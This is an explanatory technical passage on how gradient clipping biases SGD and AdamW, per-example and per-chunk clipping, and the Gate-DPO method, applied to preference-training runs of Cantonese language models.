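SGD follows the true gradient on average over many batches. Clipping can change the direction of that average when the large gradients point a different way from the small ones. Take one parameter and ten batches, nine with a gradient of −1 and one with a gradient of +12. The average is +0.3, so SGD should lower the parameter. With clipping at 1, the +12 becomes +1 and the average becomes −0.8, so SGD raises the parameter instead.

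Such a bias can also move the point where training settles. Suppose the gradient for a parameter x is x − 1 on nine batches in ten and x + 9 on the tenth. The average gradient is x, so the loss has its minimum at x = 0. If each gradient is clipped at 1, the clipped gradients average to zero at x = 0.89 instead. A threshold of 3 moves this point to x = 0.67, and only a threshold of 9 or more removes the bias.

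Nobile and Grohs (2026) show in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* that if the squared gradient norm averages σ², clipping at c shifts the average gradient by at most σ²/c. They also prove a version for noise so heavy-tailed that its variance is infinite. Plain SGD can perform poorly under such noise, and clipping is then worth the bias it adds. Convergence proofs for clipped SGD often need a very large threshold or one that grows during training, but Nobile and Grohs note that practitioners usually choose a small constant one.

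The bias carries over to AdamW because it receives the clipped gradients. The size of the bias in the Cantonese runs is unknown because it depends on how the gradients of individual batches differ in direction, and the logged norms don't measure direction. A larger batch reduces the bias. If the nine gradients of −1 and the one of +12 came from ten pairs in a single batch, the program would average them to +0.3 before the clipping step and leave the result unclipped.

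### Does clipping make a small β worse?

Kruzhilov argues that clipping raises the critical β below which ε slows AdamW, because it shrinks the gradients. This is correct for a fixed β, but the effect is tiny. In a model with 30 billion parameters, a gradient norm of 50 corresponds to a root-mean-square gradient of about 3 × 10^(−4) per parameter, so ε = 10^(−8) reduces the step by 0.003 per cent. Clipping the norm to 1 raises the reduction to 0.17 per cent.

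When every step is clipped, lowering β does not increase this reduction, because the clipped norm stays at 1. Once β is small enough for the unclipped norm to fall below the threshold, clipping stops and the original critical value of β applies. Clipping should therefore not make AdamW stop learning at a noticeably larger β, unless the threshold is so low that clipped gradients are comparable to ε.

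### The missing comparison

Cheng and colleagues had limited computing time and ran no parameter sweep for preference training. They report one preference run for each model, both with a clipping threshold of 1. The preference-training experiments in the earlier cases do not isolate the threshold's effect either. It is therefore unknown whether clipping helped the Cantonese models, harmed them or made no difference.

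The 8B run took 14 GPU-hours, so testing the effect of the clipping threshold would take little compute. The test would repeat the run with the same seed and data order at thresholds of 1, 50 and 1,000, then compare the generated text as well as the margins. If the analysis of AdamW above is right, changing the threshold should affect the 8B results more than the results of matching 30B runs, which would take 115 GPU-hours each.

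### A lower learning rate

When SGD clips at every step, lowering the threshold has the same effect as lowering the learning rate, but under AdamW only lowering the learning rate reliably shortens the steps. Lowering the learning rate also doesn't change the relative weight of the batches, so it doesn't add the kind of bias described above.

Neither change improves the direction of a step. Melo and colleagues make this point about clipping, which can shorten a harmful gradient but not change its direction. Their aggressive reinforcement-learning runs collapsed despite what appears to have been the use of clipping. The evidence that they used it is that the published gradient norms are pre-clipping values.

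A clearer example is a reinforcement-learning run that Cheng and colleagues carried out after the preference stage, in which the 30B model's gradient norm spiked to 643 and its entropy, a measure of variety, fell by 82 per cent despite clipping at 1. The reward rose higher than in any later attempt. The program that generated responses and the program that trained the model computed slightly different probabilities for the same text. When the researchers corrected for this, the gradients steadied, but entropy still fell by 54 per cent. In the successful attempt, they halved the learning rate to 5 × 10^(−6) and loosened the upper limit on ratio clipping, and entropy rose by 28 per cent. Because they made both changes at once, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the learning rate. The three failed attempts used about 775 GPU-hours.

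The main drawback of a lower learning rate is slower learning. The conservative setting of Melo and colleagues stayed stable but needed many more responses. In the experiments on vocabulary collapse, a lower rate only delayed the failure. The Cantonese preference runs already used a tenth of the learning rate of supervised fine-tuning, but the 8B model had almost finished learning to rank its pairs by step 100, so an even lower rate would probably have been enough.

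### Clipping each pair separately

Ordinary clipping averages the gradients in a batch, then shortens the result. Nobile and Grohs shorten each example's gradient before averaging, which can improve the direction of the step. Suppose that 15 pairs in a batch of 16 have gradients of length 1 in one direction, and a faulty pair has a gradient of length 100 at right angles to them. The average has a length of 6.3 and points almost entirely along the faulty gradient. Clipping the average at 1 changes only its length. Clipping each pair's gradient at 1 shortens only the faulty one, so the average points almost entirely in the direction shared by the other 15.

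Clipping each pair is harmful if the unusual pair is right and the others are misleading. In the earlier example of ten pairs in one batch, clipping the average left it at the correct value of +0.3, but clipping each pair gives −0.8. Enlarging the batch does not remove this bias.

The best evidence for the method comes from image classification. Nobile and Grohs trained AlexNet, an older image network, on the CIFAR-100 dataset using SGD with momentum:

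| Clipping | Test accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.96% | 119 minutes |
| Of the batch average | 58.84% | 122 minutes |
| Of each example | 64.64% | 162 minutes |

Per-example clipping was still well ahead after equal training time. Clipping the batch average affected only 0.13 per cent of steps, so the experiment is weak evidence about a run that clips at nearly every step. On the language model GPT-2, the extra time that per-example clipping took outweighed its benefit.

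Nobile and Grohs therefore tried a compromise for language models. Large batches often do not fit in memory, so programs process them in chunks and add up the gradients. They clipped each chunk's gradient, using AdamW and 64 chunks of eight sequences per update. At three learning rates, the final validation loss was 0.006 to 0.009 lower than with ordinary clipping, with almost no extra computation.

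Neither version has results for preference training, but the compromise would have suited the 8B Cantonese run well. That run processed its 16 pairs one at a time, so clipping each chunk would have meant clipping each pair. The program would need memory for a second set of gradients, because it must clip each pair's gradient before adding it to the total. It would also need a threshold much higher than 1. The norm of an average cannot exceed the average norm, so when the batch gradient has a norm of 50, the pairs' gradients have norms of at least 50 on average. Clipping them all at 1 would give nearly every pair that the model had not yet learned the same influence, however badly the model ranked it.

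### Gating the rejected response

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, start from a different problem, in which probability drains from the chosen, rejected and unrelated responses towards text the model already finds most likely. They point out that this can happen without an unusually large gradient, so clipping may never respond to it. Their method, Gate-DPO, looks at the rejected response's probability instead. It multiplies that response's log-ratio by a gate

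g = σ(50(s − 0.1))

where s is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The gate is 0.99 at s = 0.2, 0.5 at s = 0.1 and 0.02 at s = 0.02. A rejected response that is already improbable therefore receives little further push downwards. The program treats g as a constant when it computes the gradient. A second version sets s to the probability below which the lowest tenth of the tokens fall and uses a threshold of 0.005. Its gate never drops below 0.44.

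Mouiche and Bahi trained four models of up to seven billion parameters at β = 0.1. The table gives changes in log-probability relative to the reference model, for a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's HH data:

| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO, which pulls each log-ratio towards a fixed target | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
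| Gate-DPO, mean probability | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, lowest tenth | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

The gate stopped the chosen responses from losing probability, but so did Cal-DPO without a gate. With Gate-DPO, the chosen responses gained probability for all four models on both datasets. The size of the benefit is less certain, because in a separate sweep with the same Pythia model, data and training budget, ordinary DPO lowered the chosen responses by only 4.84. For the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the HH data, ordinary DPO lowered them by 0.06, which left the gate little to correct.

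The evidence that gating improves the text is weak. Judge models preferred the gated versions in 52 to 69 per cent of comparisons, but each comparison used only 30 prompts, giving a standard error of about nine percentage points. The judges also chose the response closer in meaning to a reference answer, which does not measure how well it is written. Sample outputs of the small Pythia model often became repetitive with or without the gate.

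Gate-DPO adds less than 5 per cent to training time because the program already computes the token probabilities. It would probably have done little for the Cantonese models. Their chosen responses were gaining probability anyway, and the models wrote the rejected responses themselves, so most of the rejected responses should have started well above the gate's threshold. In the 8B run, the reported reward of −76, spread over about 730 tokens, lowers the average token probability by a tenth, or by two thirds if the reward includes β. Gating would not make clipping less frequent either, because it slows the growth of the margin, which keeps σ(−βΔ) higher for longer and tends to keep the gradients large.
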